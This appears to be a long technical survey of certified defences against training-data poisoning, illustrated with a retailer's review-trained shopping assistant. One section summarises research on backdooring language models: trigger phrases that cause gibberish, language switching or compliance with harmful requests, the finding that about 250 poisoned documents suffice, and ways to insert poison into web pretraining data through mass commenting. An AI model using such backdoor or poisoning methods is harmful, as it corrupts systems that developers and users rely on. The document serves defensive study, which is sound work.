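In an extreme case, a classifier separated handwritten ones from sevens by first sorting the images into two clusters without using labels. The labels were needed only to identify which cluster was which, so every correct answer stayed correct with 5,952 of the 13,007 labels flipped. This method could help a company that takes its own photographs and pays outsiders to label them, but not a retailer whose sellers write the reviews, because they control the text as well as the labels.

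### Comparing a count with a real attacker

An operator who uses a partition vote doesn't have to choose an attack budget in advance. The votes give a separate certified count for each answer, so one answer might withstand 20 changes to the training data and another none. Someone still has to judge whether the attacker stayed within that count, because the votes don't show how many changes were made.

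A retailer has some evidence for estimating how many reviews an attacker controls, such as whether reviewers bought the product and what fake reviews cost. A guarantee that covers up to nine malicious examples, the CIFAR-10 median, would be of little use for product reviews, since a single seller could post ten in an afternoon.

A high certified count, like a large radius, is no evidence that an attack hasn't happened. Suppose honest reviews would have produced a 26–24 vote for kettle A. A seller adds 20 fake reviews, which switch 20 models' votes from A to kettle B. B now wins 44–6 with a certified count of 19, assuming it wins ties. The certificate is true, because 19 changes can't reverse B's win, but the seller had already made 20. A retailer who trusted answers with high counts would prefer this result to the honest 26–24 one, which has a count of at most one.

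Certified counts are also pessimistic estimates of accuracy under attack on a whole test set. Levine and Feizi let the attacker poison the maximum number of examples separately for each test image, although a real attacker has to choose one set of poisoned examples for all of them. If an attacker could change either of two correct answers but not both at once, neither would be certified, yet the model would still get at least one right.

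Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, measured this effect for a single change to the CIFAR-10 training set. With 50 parts, 67.9% of test images were individually certified, while accuracy on the whole test set was guaranteed to be at least 68.8%. The difference is small for one change, and calculating the joint figure for larger attacks takes a lot of computation.

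### Finite Aggregation and larger datasets

The same paper's main contribution is a way to get higher counts from the same amount of data. The basic partition vote treats every poisoned example as switching a vote from the winner to the rival. That is too pessimistic when the affected model was already voting for the rival, because the attacker gains nothing from that model. Finite Aggregation uses this fact by letting each example influence a small group of models whose votes the operator can inspect.

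Finite Aggregation splits the data into k × d small parts and uses each part to train d of its k × d models. Each model still trains on about 1/k of the data, so its accuracy barely changes. An inserted example can affect d models, but its greatest possible effect depends on how those models vote.

For example, take k = 50 and d = 25, which gives 1,250 models. Suppose they vote 850 to 400, the same 68% to 32% split as in the earlier example, and every group of 25 models votes 17 to 8. A poisoned example can then switch at most 17 votes, which shrinks the gap by at most 34. The gap is 450, so the answer survives 13 insertions instead of nine.

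Real votes aren't spread so evenly, and the proof must assume the attacker picks the most damaging groups. With k = 50 and d = 32 on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues raised the certified count for 38% of test images, by an average of 1.2 changes. The share of images correctly classified and certified against ten changes rose from 46.4% to 50.3%. The largest gains on MNIST and GTSRB were 3.05 and 4.77 percentage points. Accuracy without an attack stayed about the same, but the operator had to train 32 times as many models.

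Some related methods train each model on a random sample of the data instead of a fixed part. Unlike the certificates from fixed methods, theirs have a small chance of being wrong, such as 0.1% in the experiments that Wang and colleagues cite. Wang and colleagues warn that in an online service this chance adds up as the number of queries grows.

Wang and Feizi tested the partition vote on a much larger dataset, ImageNet shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, with 1.28 million training images. A single model classified 52.5% of test images correctly. Voting among three models reduced accuracy to 35.9%, and voting among 16 reduced it to 18.3%. Even a unanimous vote of 16 models has a certified count of at most eight, or about 0.0006% of the training set.

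The main obstacle was that a sixteenth of the data wasn't enough to learn a thousand classes. When Wang and Feizi counted a result as correct if the right class was anywhere in the top 100, accuracy fell only from 97.0% to 83.2%, so the method could suit large datasets with easier tasks. Computing time was a smaller problem. Wang and Feizi made each model narrower as the number of models grew, and training all 16 took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for the single large model. Running them on 50,000 images took longer, about two minutes instead of 15 seconds.

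A partition vote can also weaken attacks that are larger than its certified count. Wang and Feizi planted a backdoor by adding a black square to 32 training images and changing their labels. The trigger worked on 70.3% of test images against the single model and on 22.5% against the vote of 16. But with 384 poisoned images, it worked on more than 97% against both. These results cover one simple attack, and a more careful attacker might do better.

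### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Certified counts may be this low because the methods are weak or because the problem is hard. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjectured that if the most data-efficient way of learning a task needs n clean examples for an accurate prediction, no defence trained on N examples can tolerate more than N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor.

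In the formal version, which concerns a single input, let n be the smallest number of randomly drawn clean examples from which some plausible learning method gives that input its most likely label with at least a fixed probability. The conjecture is that for any learning method and any training set size N, an attacker can reduce the chance of a correct answer to that of a random guess by changing, on average, no more than a constant times N/n examples. The attacker knows the true distribution of the data and can both insert and delete examples. Because n depends on the input, some inputs are easier to attack than others. For example, handwritten 6s, 8s and 9s are easier to confuse than 1s, which are usually easy to learn.

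If an attacker poisons N/n of the N examples in a dataset, a random sample of n examples will contain one poisoned example on average. A learner that needs n examples to learn the task then can't expect a clean sample. For a dataset of 50,000 examples and a task that needs 1,000, the attacker reaches this point by poisoning about 50 examples.

Wang and colleagues support the conjecture with proofs for simple tasks. In one, the m possible inputs have unrelated labels, so a learner can only memorise them. It needs roughly m random examples to have a good chance of seeing any given input. About N/m of the N training examples are copies of that input, and an attacker who rewrites them destroys all the information about it. In another task, the learner already knows how the inputs divide into k classes and only has to learn each class's label. It needs about k examples, and poisoning about N/k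 of the training examples defeats any defence.

They also give a more general argument. Suppose the data could come from either of two distributions, U or V, which require different answers for the same input. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that U and V give to any event. Wang and colleagues proved two facts:

- With n examples, the probability that a learner gives a particular answer can differ between U and V by at most nδ. If δ is 0.01, the learner needs at least 50 examples before this difference can reach 50 percentage points.
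- An attacker can make N examples from U look exactly like N examples from V by changing δN of them on average. If δ is 0.01, that is 1% of the training set, and no defence can then tell the two cases apart.

In a third task, the examples in each of k classes follow a bell-shaped distribution around an unknown centre. A number Δ between 0 and 1 reflects how much closer the input is to the correct centre than to the next one. Wang and colleagues proved that accurate learning needs at least about k/Δ examples, and that poisoning a share of about Δ/k of the training examples is enough to defeat any defence.

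This fits the conjectured pattern if n is close to k/Δ, but k/Δ is only a lower bound on n. By a standard result in statistics, the number of examples needed to tell apart two bell curves with close centres grows with 1/Δ². If the true n is nearer k/Δ², then N/n is smaller than the number of poisoned examples used in the proof, and the proof doesn't show that N/n would be enough. The argument therefore doesn't prove the conjecture for classes that nearly overlap.

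If the conjecture is right, other defences could improve on the certified count of a partition vote only by a constant factor. A vote among N/n models, each trained on n examples, has a certified count of about half the winning margin times N/n. For the 34–16 vote, with 50,000 examples in parts of 1,000, N/n is 50 and the margin is 36%, which gives a count of nine. A constant factor might still matter to an operator, since the difference between a certified count of nine and one of 50 could decide whether one determined seller succeeds.

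The other way to raise the count is to use models that learn from fewer examples. Wang and colleagues did this with stronger data augmentation, which means training on automatically altered copies of each image. Their models matched the earlier accuracy with half as much data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third as much on GTSRB. They could therefore use more parts, which roughly doubled the certified counts on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled them on GTSRB at similar accuracy.

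Pretraining could reduce the amount of data each model needs even further. For example, a developer could fine-tune copies of one language model on separate parts of a company's documents and let them vote on a classification. The certified count would then cover only those documents. A poisoned web page in the shared pretraining data could influence every copy, so the proof would fail because it relies on each change affecting at most one vote. To cover the pretraining data as well, the developer would have to split it and pretrain a separate model on each part.

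### Bounding every model that training could produce

Partition votes require the operator to train many models, each on a fraction of the data. Another approach leaves ordinary training largely unchanged. It works out every setting of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that an attack could produce. If the model gives the same answer under all of those settings, that answer is certified.

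Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, track an interval of possible values for each parameter:

1. Start each interval at the parameter's known initial value.
2. For each batch of training data, bound the gradient that every example could contribute under any parameter values in the current intervals. The gradient is the direction in which training adjusts the parameters.
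3. Assume that the attacker controls up to a fixed number of examples in the batch, and that each pushes the gradient as far as possible.
4. Update the intervals to contain every result, and continue with the next batch.
5. After training, bound the model's outputs over the final intervals. Certify an answer if its score is always the highest.

If the attacker can write anything, the method requires gradient clipping, which limits how much any one example can contribute, because a single example could otherwise have an enormous gradient. Suppose a parameter starts at 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and the average gradient over a batch of 100 examples is 0.2. If clipping keeps each contribution between −1 and 1, replacing one example can change the average by at most 2/100. The average gradient then lies between 0.18 and 0.22, and the new parameter value lies between 0.978 and 0.982. At the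 next step, the gradients of the honest examples are also uncertain, because they depend on the parameter.

The assumed number of poisoned examples applies to each batch, not to the whole dataset. A limit of 100 per batch covers an attacker who controls 100 examples in total, since no batch can contain more than 100 of them. This limit is cautious because the calculation assumes 100 new poisoned examples in every batch.

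Sosnin and colleagues applied the method to networks that are small by current standards. One network classified retinal scans as normal or abnormal. It had two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 neurons. They trained it without scans of one disease, then fine-tuned only the final part on batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed that disease. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new disease from about 50% to more than 80%. Against an attacker who could only change labels, the guaranteed accuracy stayed above the level before fine-tuning until the attacker controlled about 600 labels per batch.

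That is 10% of each batch, a far larger share than voting across partitions can certify on CIFAR-10. But the task had only two classes, the attacker couldn't alter the images, and most of the network was fixed before any poisoned data arrived. The guarantees were weaker when the attacker could replace whole examples.

The method's main weakness is its overly wide intervals. It assumes the worst case for each parameter separately, though no single attack may be able to cause them all. This excess width grows with each layer and training step, so useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual. Tasks with many classes are especially difficult. On MNIST, Sosnin and colleagues got only limited guarantees even after reducing each image to 32 numbers and training a linear classifier.

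*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) reduces this excess by solving an optimisation problem for each training step. In the paper's example, a small network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 2, and computes −max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂). Interval arithmetic bounds the two terms separately, which gives a range of −4 to 2. But the result could reach 2 only if x₁ were 0 in the first term and 2 in the second. Treating x₁ as the same number in both terms gives the true range, −4 to 0.

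The optimiser finds the lowest and highest values each parameter could reach after one complete step, and the method carries those intervals into the next step. On a simple two-dimensional dataset of 100 training points, where an attacker could move every point by up to ε = 0.01, Lorenz and colleagues certified 81.4% accuracy, compared with 69.0% for the older method of Sosnin and colleagues. At ε = 0.0001, the older method did slightly better.

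The extra precision takes much longer to compute. One pass through the data took 4.8 seconds with the standard network in these experiments, which had two layers and 102 parameters, and 27.7 seconds with 152 parameters. Most of the experiments also limit how far each example can move. The method can limit the number of altered examples instead, but only when training uses the whole dataset as a single batch.

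It can also handle other descriptions of what might have changed. Lorenz and colleagues trained a model on a health survey of 714 older adults, some of whom had skipped questions. They let each missing answer about mental health take any valid value and showed that 98.6% of the model's predictions would stay the same whatever those people had answered. Here too, the guarantee doesn't need to limit the content or measure changes from an original, because the operator knows exactly which entries are uncertain.

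In February 2026, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues put the whole of training and testing into one optimisation problem in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*. A yes-or-no variable for each example records whether the attacker has changed it, and a constraint limits how many examples the attacker can change. Any solution the optimiser finds is a working attack, and any bound it proves on an attack's effect is a valid certificate. When the effect of the best attack found equals the bound, that value is the exact worst case for that training run.

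So far, this works only for tiny problems. The models had a single linear layer and between 80 and 320 training examples. On a dataset of 100 points, the optimiser found the exact worst case within an hour only when the attacker could flip fewer than six labels. For six or more, its certificate was still valid but possibly pessimistic. The interval-based methods guaranteed only 0% accuracy in all of these experiments, which Sosnin and colleagues attribute to the small datasets. Researchers can therefore use exact answers on small problems to see how much of a weak guarantee comes from the attacker's power and how much from imprecise bounds.

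All three methods start from a known initial model. The exact method also fixes the order of the training data and puts each poisoned example in the place of the one it replaces. A certificate for one training run doesn't automatically apply to a run with a different random seed.

### Attackers who react while data keeps arriving

New reviews arrive every day, the retailer retrains the assistant on them, and sellers can see what it recommends before they decide what to post next. An attacker who responds to the model in this way is called a dynamic attacker. Sosnin and colleagues include attackers who change their aims during training in the threat model for their exact method. They cite *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025), which develops robustness certificates against poisoning that adapts as data comes in.

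A certified count still holds when an attacker reacts to the model. A partition vote with a count of nine covers any nine changes, including nine reviews that a seller wrote one at a time after checking the assistant's latest answers. But if the retailer keeps all past reviews and the seller posts one fake review a week, the total keeps growing and exceeds the original count in the tenth week, when the guarantee no longer applies.

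Retraining on more data raises the count, but perhaps not quickly enough. Suppose the retailer begins with 50,000 reviews in 50 parts and receives 1,000 new ones a week, enough for one more part. If the winning margin stays at 36%, each new part adds 0.18 to the certified count, while the seller adds one fake review each week. The count is ten when the seller posts the eleventh fake review, so the additional honest data delays the failure by only one week.

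The retailer could instead divide the data by time. Wang and Feizi mention Temporal Aggregation, which trains models on data from different periods and certifies answers against attacks that start too late or are too brief to change them. If each model learned from a separate month of reviews, a seller active in only two months could affect only two votes, however many reviews they posted. This requires reliable dates, which the retailer can record as reviews arrive. A seller who posted a few reviews every month could still eventually affect most of the models.

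Honest data can also change in response to an attack. If fake reviews cause the assistant to recommend a kettle, more customers will buy it and some will write genuine reviews. Those reviews wouldn't exist without the attack, so the training set differs from its untampered version by more than the seller's fake reviews. Nine fake reviews might lead to hundreds of genuine ones. A certificate that allows nine changes doesn't cover that difference, even if the retailer correctly counted every review the seller wrote.

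## Bounding the share of data that is poisoned

A retailer that keeps collecting reviews may find it easier to assume that at most 1% of them are fake than that at most nine are. Guarantees of this kind assume a limit on the poisoned share η, the fraction of training examples that the attacker controls. Like certified counts, they hold whatever the attacker writes in those examples. But most of them protect only a model's average accuracy, so the attacker can still influence which answers are wrong.

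### The limit for malicious noise

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li studied malicious noise, a model of these attacks that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985. A learning algorithm receives labelled examples one at a time. With probability η, the attacker chooses the example and its label. Otherwise, the algorithm gets a random honest example with the correct label. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the correct rule, the distribution of honest data and the algorithm's internal state. The algorithm succeeds if, with high probability, it finds a rule whose error rate on honest data is below a target e.

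Kearns and Li proved that an algorithm can guarantee this for every distribution of honest data only if

η < e / (1 + e).

For a target error of 1%, the poisoned share of the data, η, has to be below 0.01/1.01, or about 0.99%. At or above this limit, more data or computing time doesn't help, because the attacker can make two different truths produce identical data.

In a simplified version of the proof, the retailer wants a model that flags reviews reporting a safety fault, with an error rate below 1%. The phrase "the lid clicks" appears in 1% of honest reviews. In world A, all of those reviews report a fault, while in world B, none of them do. All other reviews are the same in both worlds.

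1. The retailer collects 10,000 honest reviews, and 100 of them contain the phrase. Their correct label is "fault" in world A and "no fault" in world B.
2. The attacker adds 100 more reviews with the phrase and gives them whichever label is wrong.
3. In both worlds, the retailer now has 100 reviews with the phrase labelled "fault", 100 labelled "no fault" and the same 9,900 others.
4. Any algorithm therefore behaves the same way in both worlds. In at least one of them, it gets the phrase wrong at least half the time, which means errors on 1% of honest reviews and a missed target.

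The attacker wrote 100 of the 10,100 reviews, or 0.99%. In general, the attacker has to match the number of disputed honest examples, which are a share e of the honest data. If η is the attacker's share of all the data, this requires η = e(1 − η), so η = e/(1 + e). Collecting more reviews doesn't help, because the attacker can keep the same share by adding 10,000 fakes to a million honest reviews. An attacker with a larger share can create the same tie by submitting honest examples some of the time.

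Random mistakes do much less harm than malicious ones, because an attacker can aim every error at the same phrase. If careless staff mislabelled 30% of reviews at random, about 70 of the 100 honest reviews with the phrase would still have the right label, so the majority label would be correct. Kearns and Li note that when there are finitely many possible rules, an algorithm can tolerate random label errors at any rate below one half.

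Kearns and Li also showed that, with finitely many possible rules and enough data, choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples works whenever η is below e/4, or 0.25% for a 1% target error. Finding that rule can take impractically long.

Learning requires much more data as the poisoned share η approaches the limit. According to *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise*, an algorithm needs on the order of e/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where e is the target error, Δ is the gap between η and the limit, and d measures how complex the possible rules are. For a 1% target error, the first term is 10,000 when η is 0.1 percentage points below the limit and a million when it is 0.01 points below.

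An attacker who can replace honest examples is stronger still. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes malicious noise, which corrupts a random subset of the examples, from nasty noise, where the attacker picks the subset. In the example above, an attacker with access to the retailer's database could create a 50–50 tie by relabeling 50 of the 100 honest reviews, which changes only 0.5% of the data. A share-based guarantee therefore has to specify whether the attacker can only add examples or can also change existing ones.

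### Removing outliers before training

The e/(1 + e) limit applies to the worst possible honest data, and a real dataset may be easier to defend. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) gives a way to find out how much damage an attacker could do for a particular dataset and defence.

One defence removes outliers and then trains a linear classifier on the rest. It discards an example that lies too far from the centre of its labelled class, or too far along the line between the two class centres. The attacker can add any examples that pass this filter.

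The bound on the damage comes from comparing the trained model with any fixed model θ. Training minimises the total loss, a penalty for wrong or hesitant predictions, over everything that passes the filter. The trained model's total loss is therefore no higher than θ's. The loss of θ on each poisoned example is at most its loss on the worst example that could pass the filter. Since losses are never negative, the trained model's loss on the clean data alone can't exceed the total either. If there are r poisoned examples for every clean one, this gives

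loss on clean data ≤ (θ's average loss on clean data) + r × (θ's worst loss on any example that passes).

For example, if θ has an average clean loss of 0.04 and a worst loss of 0.2, and r is 0.3, the bound is 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10. Steinhardt and colleagues used an algorithm to search for the θ with the lowest bound. The worst examples found during the search form a working attack, so they could check how close the bound was to the damage an attacker could actually cause.

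For the certificate to hold, the dataset has to be large enough for the loss on clean training data to be close to the loss on new data, and removing outliers must not change the clean data much. The proof also requires a convex loss, which keeps training from getting stuck in a poor solution, so it doesn't cover neural networks.

Steinhardt and colleagues measure the size of an attack relative to the clean data, so their "30%" means 30 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones, or η ≈ 23%. The table converts their figures to η. MNIST-1-7 contains handwritten ones and sevens, Dogfish contains photographs of dogs and fish, and IMDB contains 25,000 reviews labelled as positive or negative.

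| Dataset | How the filter gets the class centres | η | Test error under the strongest attack tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | Knows the true centres | 23% | At most 4% |
| Dogfish | Knows the true centres | 23% | At most 4% |
| IMDB | Knows the true centres | 2.9% | 23%, up from 12% |
| MNIST-1-7 | Calculates them from the poisoned data | 23% | 40%, up from 1% |
| Dogfish | Calculates them from the poisoned data | 23% | 22%, up from 1% |

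With the true centres, the certified upper bounds on error were 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish. This doesn't contradict Kearns and Li, whose limit for a 4% error is a poisoned share of 3.8%, because their proof needs inputs that could plausibly have either label. Ones and sevens form two well-separated clusters, so a filter that uses their true centres will reject an image of a seven labelled as a one.

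The review data is much harder to defend. About 750 fake reviews nearly doubled the error rate, even though the filter used the true centres. The classifier used counts of 89,527 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive. Steinhardt and colleagues concluded that the extra words gave the attacker more ways to write damaging reviews that still looked typical. The retailer's data is of the same kind, so it may be similarly hard to defend.

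No real operator knows the true centres, and the last two rows of the table show how much this matters. The attacker can add poisoned examples that pull the calculated centre to one side, which moves the filter and lets worse examples through. When η was below about 5%, the filter still protected both image datasets.

Calculating the bound requires clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend using the bound to compare defences at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a deployed system. A later paper, *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), found that attackers could often defeat this type of filter by poisoning a small fraction of the data.

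### Average accuracy and single answers

A limit on average error doesn't protect any particular customer or product. If the shopping assistant answers 100,000 questions a day with a guaranteed error rate of at most 1%, it could still give 1,000 wrong answers a day, all about kettles.

In *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022), Balcan and colleagues developed a guarantee for individual answers. For each input, a robustly-reliable learner returns an answer and a number η. The answer is guaranteed to be correct if the attacker controlled at most a fraction η of the training set.

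The value of η can come from comparing the rules the learner might have chosen. Suppose there are 10,000 training reviews. The best rule that labels a new review "no fault" disagrees with 20 of them, and the best rule that labels it "fault" disagrees with 320. The correct rule disagrees only with poisoned examples, so if the attacker wrote fewer than 320, the correct rule must answer "no fault". The learner can therefore return "no fault" with a guarantee for any η below 3.2%. For the phrase "the lid clicks", either answer would conflict with 100 of the 10,100 reviews, so the guarantee would hold only below 0.99%, which is again the Kearns and Li limit.

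This guarantee is stronger than a certified count, which shows only that an answer would stay the same. But it assumes that the correct rule is among those the learner considers and that honest examples are always labeled correctly. Any reviews that honest customers mislabel use up part of the budget.

This method is hard to apply to large neural networks because they are too flexible. For almost any new input, there are two settings of the network's parameters that fit every training example but give different answers, so the learner can't guarantee either answer for any η above zero. To get a useful guarantee, a developer has to restrict the possible rules, for example to linear ones, and then the correct rule may not be among them.

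### Backdoors that need a fixed number of documents

Backdoor attacks largely avoid the need to match honest examples with poisoned ones. In the proof above, the attacker had to match 100 honest reviews that used the same phrase. If the trigger is a phrase that honest people never write, the attacker only has to supply enough examples for the model to learn the association. Average accuracy on honest inputs may not change at all.

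Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned examples an attack needs when developers train language models from scratch. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

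The backdoor caused a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues judged success by the rise in perplexity, which measures how unpredictable text is. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded.

With 250 documents, the attack worked at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200. With 100 documents, it failed. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens:

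| Model size | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6 billion | 0.0070% |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The share of poisoned data sufficient for the attack fell by a factor of more than 40 from the first row to the last, while the number of poisoned documents stayed the same. A developer who tested only the 600-million-parameter model on 12 billion tokens might conclude that an attacker needs 0.0035% of the data. For the largest model, that share would be about 5,400 documents, more than 20 times as many as the attack needed. Earlier experiments often assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data, which is about 155,000 documents for 260 billion tokens. Both percentages make attacks on large models look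 harder than they are.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern for two other behaviours. In one experiment, they resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned chat models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples mattered most there too, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

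Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive the further training that turns a language model into an assistant, though continued training on clean data did weaken the language-switching backdoor. They also left open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned documents.

Research from 2026 supports the main finding but limits how far it extends. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately across 161 fine-tuning runs and found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples. No attack with fewer than 750 worked, even when they made up 49% of the data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more complex behaviour after clean post-training. It found that 250 poisoned documents had no effect on models of up to 4 billion parameters,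 but that poisoning 0.1% of the data could have a strong effect. The figure of 250 is therefore specific to a simple behaviour and is neither a safe threshold nor a universal requirement.

Adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by another copy of the model instructed to answer in German. The requests for these lists all came from a user named Michael, and the lists contained no German words. After this training, the model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists for other users, the poisoned share fell from 100% to less than 5%, but the model answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael.

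Clarke and colleagues suggest that clean examples help the model learn the backdoor by providing a contrast. If every training example contains both the task and the trigger, the model can't tell which of them goes with the unusual behaviour. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger show that the trigger is responsible. They saw the same effect in a small classifier of handwritten digits, where extra clean data raised the backdoor's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5%. They still found that a minimum number of poisoned examples was necessary.

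An experiment that poisons a fixed share of the data can miss a backdoor that works at a lower share. A proof that covers every attack up to a stated poisoned share η doesn't have this weakness, but nobody has such a proof for a large language model.

The poisoned share, η, still matters for a model's general quality. For *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted part of the pretraining data without planting a backdoor, using larger shares than most backdoor studies. The loss of quality on clean text was roughly proportional to a power of η, with an exponent that depended on model size and training time. Limiting η can therefore help an operator guard against vandalism across a whole dataset, but guarding against a hidden trigger requires a limit on the number of poisoned examples.

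### Who could know η

These guarantees are useful only if someone supplies a value for η. Kearns and Li give their algorithms only an upper bound on η, because they don't expect anyone to know the exact rate and think it's reasonable to expect it to vary over time.

The operator can't tell from the data alone what share of it is poisoned. If 100 reviews say that a clicking lid is a fault and 100 say it isn't, an attacker may have written half of them, or honest customers may disagree. As with a count, the operator needs evidence from outside the text, such as an investigation of a random sample of reviewers.

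*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates how much an attacker could plausibly insert into web training data by posting comments on public pages. It puts the chance that a comment ends up in a training dataset at 0.13%, after losses during crawling and filtering. At that rate, getting 250 documents into the data would require comments on about 190,000 pages. The paper gives a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages and considers this feasible with automated commenting.

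Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of a typical pretraining dataset. Each figure covers only one route into the data, and an attacker could use several, so neither is an upper bound on η.

Suppose, though, that a developer could show η was at most 0.27%. The Kearns and Li limit would allow an average error rate slightly above 0.27%, which would be excellent for most purposes. But in a dataset of 260 billion tokens, 0.27% is about 700 million tokens, more than 1,600 times the number in the 250 documents. So this bound could be enough to guarantee average accuracy but useless for ruling out a backdoor.

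### When most of the data is dishonest

An operator may not be able to assume that most of the data is genuine. For a new product with few buyers, a seller could write 80% of the reviews.

If 20% of the reviews are honest, the attacker can write the other 80% as four sets of the same size, each as consistent and realistic as the honest set but supporting a different conclusion. No algorithm can tell from the reviews alone which of the five sets is honest.

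Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, in *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016), studied two ways to learn something useful in this situation. The first is list-decodable learning, in which the algorithm returns a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be close to the truth. In the example, the list needs at least five entries, one for each plausible set. In general it needs about 1/(1 − η) entries, so if 99% of the data is poisoned, it needs at least 100.

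The guarantee requires the honest data to be well behaved, for instance with values that don't spread too widely around their average. The attacker's data can be anything. The algorithm also needs a lower limit on the honest share to determine how long the list should be.

The drawback is that the operator doesn't get a single answer. A list of five possible ratings for a kettle may be useful to an analyst who can investigate them, but the shopping assistant has to recommend something. If it picked a candidate at random, it would be wrong most of the time, and if it picked the one with the most supporting reviews, the attacker could decide the outcome by making one fake set larger than the rest.

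The second approach, semi-verified learning, uses a small set of examples that the operator knows to be honest. The algorithm can produce a list of candidate models from the untrusted data and then use the trusted examples to choose one. If one of five candidates classifies 95% of honest reviews correctly and the others at most 80%, the retailer would rarely choose the wrong one after testing them on 100 trusted reviews.

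To estimate a simple quantity such as an average rating, the retailer could use only the 100 trusted reviews. The untrusted data becomes useful when the model has many more parameters than there are trusted examples. A hundred reviews are far too few to learn how thousands of words relate to safety faults, but they may be enough to choose among five models that have already learned this.

When a learner uses trusted data to choose from a list of candidate estimates, its answer can't be more accurate than the best candidate. According to *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025), previous algorithms could produce only low-accuracy lists, so learners that chose from them also had large errors. The paper looks for methods that produce more accurate candidates. It also says that the best way to combine a few trusted examples with many untrusted ones was still an open question.

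*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* points out that trusted data may be expensive or impossible to collect, and that an operator who could afford a large amount of it could train on that alone and avoid the problem. The retailer might have to buy kettles and pay people to test them. A small trusted set is also an obvious target, because every later choice depends on it. An attacker who got a few dozen examples past the people checking them could make the retailer choose the wrong candidate, even if the list contained a good one.

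## Counting sources, and attackers who create new ones

Attackers usually gain control of data one source at a time. Someone who hacks a website can rewrite every page on it, and a seller with a review account can post as many reviews as the shop allows. If one account posts 1,000 fake reviews, a guarantee has to cover 1,000 poisoned examples if it is stated in terms of examples, but only one corrupt account if it is stated in terms of sources.

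Source-level guarantees assume a limit on the number of corrupt sources or on the corrupted-source share α, the fraction of sources that the attacker controls. A corrupt source can contribute any amount of data, with any content. The guarantees require the operator to tell sources apart, which is difficult when attackers can create new ones.

### Keeping each source in one part

The retailer can certify its model against a number of corrupt accounts, rather than a number of corrupt reviews, by changing one step of the partition vote. It assigns each review to a part by hashing the name of the account that posted it instead of the review's text, so all of an account's reviews go into the same part. An attacker with r accounts can then influence at most r models, and the earlier vote theorem applies to accounts. If 50 models vote 34 to 16 and the winner also wins ties, nine corrupt accounts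 cannot change the answer, whether each posted one review or 10,000.

*The poison of dimensionality* (2024) recommends a similar separation, which it calls source-based learning. Security then depends on the fraction of malicious users that the system accepts, not on how much data they submit.

The retailer needs authenticated source labels, meaning proof that the account named on a review posted it. If a seller could put any name on a review, 500 fake reviews could carry 500 different names and reach every part. The guarantee would then cover only a limited number of fake examples, rather than a limited number of malicious sources.

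The label also has to identify who wrote the content, not just who hosts it. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) documents Wikipedia articles that link to a large network of pro-Kremlin websites. A developer who treated Wikipedia as one honest source would miss anything such a network's supporters had added.

Sources of very different sizes cause another problem. If one marketplace supplies 40% of the reviews, only one of the 50 models learns from them, and the remaining 60% is split among the other 49.

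### A certificate counted in clients

In federated learning, many phones or organisations train a shared model without handing over their data. A server sends the current model to these clients, each client trains it on its own data, and the server combines the updates they send back. A limit on poisoned examples doesn't help here, because a malicious client can poison all of its data or send a made-up update.

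*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applies the partition vote to clients. The server gives each client a permanent user ID at registration and hashes the IDs to divide the clients into groups. Each group trains its own model.

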